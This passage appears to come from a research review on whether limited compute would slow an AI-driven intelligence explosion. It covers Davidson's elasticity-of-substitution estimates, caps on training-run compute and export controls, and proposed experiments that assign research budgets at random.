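Forethought accepts that progress at fixed compute was slower in the past, but argues that this may be a poor guide to the future. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms useful, researchers have had years to search for those that matter at small scales but little time to search for those that matter only at the largest. If developers first increased training runs to 10^32 FLOP and then automated research, the automated researchers might find many useful algorithms that don't help at today's scales.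 A large expansion of compute could therefore make a later intelligence explosion more likely, even if no more chips arrived during the explosion.

The argument is coherent, but there is little evidence about how many such algorithms exist. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks may be one example, since it needs a base model that sometimes solves them. The Transformer is a counterexample, because it beat earlier systems in experiments that would take a few hours on modern chips.

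### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives the fullest argument that compute may not stop such an explosion. Economists' estimates of σ, mostly from industries such as manufacturing, range from about 0.45 to 0.87. In the CES formula, these values would cap AI progress at 2 to 100 times its present speed, even with unlimited labor. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research.

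The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, while automation could raise research labor by many orders of magnitude. Most are also short-run estimates. A factory with twice as many workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but its managers can reorganize it over time. Automated researchers might reorganize their work in days. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best.

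Researchers with abundant labor could also save compute by designing better experiments, stopping bad runs early and extrapolating from smaller models. Davidson finds it implausible that all this could speed up progress less than tenfold, which rules out most of the economists' range. Davidson thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. At those values, limited compute would hardly slow an explosion until research labor had grown by several orders of magnitude.

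One of Davidson's arguments is that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, as it should have if near-frontier experiments were essential to it. Researchers can now run far fewer of these experiments, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. Scale-dependent gains weaken this argument, because larger training runs can keep measured progress fast even when researchers find fewer new ideas.

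In a reply to Davidson, a reader questions the CES formula because its ceiling depends on assuming that labor and compute are in balance today. If the field had all its present chips but only one slow researcher, the same calculation would suggest that unlimited labor could speed up research only a few-fold, which is clearly wrong. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and labor by three or four, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were in balance now.

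Davidson and Ho disagree less than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. Ho puts the chance of software progress of that size at about 15%.

### Caps on training runs

Some proposals to slow the development of dangerous AI would cap the compute of any single training run. Better algorithms weaken such a cap over time. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a developer at the cap could match a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP in about four years. If efficiency doubled every 13 months, it would take about seven. If efficiency gains depend on scale, a cap holds for longer and there is less need to also restrict algorithmic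 research, a restriction that the proposal's backers expect to be controversial.

*AI 2040*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes the opposite policy of letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. This would be harder if algorithmic gains grow with compute. If an algorithm's gain rises by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, as Tian and colleagues found for one mixture-of-experts design, it would quadruple over that range. Researchers would then be more likely to notice it, even with poor settings or little research taste. Larger runs could also make new kinds of algorithms useful, and regulators would not know in advance which ones to suppress.

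A cap on the compute used in a single run differs from a cut in the total research budget. A laboratory with 10^27 FLOP for experiments could run ten tests at 10^26 FLOP or 1,000 at 10^24. If the cap lowers the target scale to 10^24, the laboratory can test many ideas at full size instead of extrapolating from smaller runs. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this would relieve the shortage of frontier-scale experiments. A cap that left research budgets alone could therefore speed up the search for algorithms that work well just below it, offsetting some of the benefit of the slower historical rate.

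Sanderson and colleagues put more weight on algorithmic gains that do not require large amounts of compute. They argue that language models would keep improving even if the world's compute stopped growing, because changes such as rotary position encoding and layer normalization help small models too. They also cite DeepSeek-V3, which performed nearly as well as the best models of its time despite export controls on advanced chips. They conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but not stop it, and that governments also need to follow algorithmic research.

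Experiments by Sanderson and colleagues support the claim that compute-independent gains exist. They do not show how often researchers find new ones, which determines how long a compute cap would remain effective. DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence for progress without scale because it relied on a mixture-of-experts design, which Sanderson and colleagues classify as compute-dependent.

Barnett similarly concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries much, since those countries already have enough chips for most of the experiments in the catalog. But benefiting fully from an algorithm can take more compute than discovering it. A country with few chips might invent the next Transformer and still get only a fraction of the gain available to a country that can train much larger models.

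### Assigning research budgets at random

The data from companies can't show how much compute limits research, because companies choose their own budgets. Smaller studies have the same problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of AI coding agents. Among runs with the same agent and model, it found a correlation of 0.55 between the share of the compute budget a run used and its score. Extra compute may have improved the results, but an agent may also have kept going for longer when its search was going well.

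Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, which would avoid this problem. Differences in progress between the groups would reflect the budgets and not the quality of the researchers. Varying the amount of labor as well would allow a direct estimate of σ, but the variation would have to be large. With five times the labor and the same compute, research speeds up 2.2 times under Cobb-Douglas and 2.0 times if σ is 0.71, a difference few experiments could detect. With 100 times the labor, the speedups are 10 and 3.9.

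Researchers may be able to run an experiment with 100 times as many AI agents, which would be impractical with people. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a suitable test environment. The experimenter sets an agent's total budget, and the software deducts from it when the agent generates data, trains models or evaluates them. Everything stops when the budget runs out. The experimenter can then change only the budget and measure how the agent's results change.

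Such an experiment would also have to measure the resulting algorithms at several scales. Otherwise, a group with a small budget might appear to do well because it had found algorithms that help only small models. A team with few chips can also borrow published ideas that other teams tested with many, so its progress would overstate what research could achieve if everyone's compute were cut.
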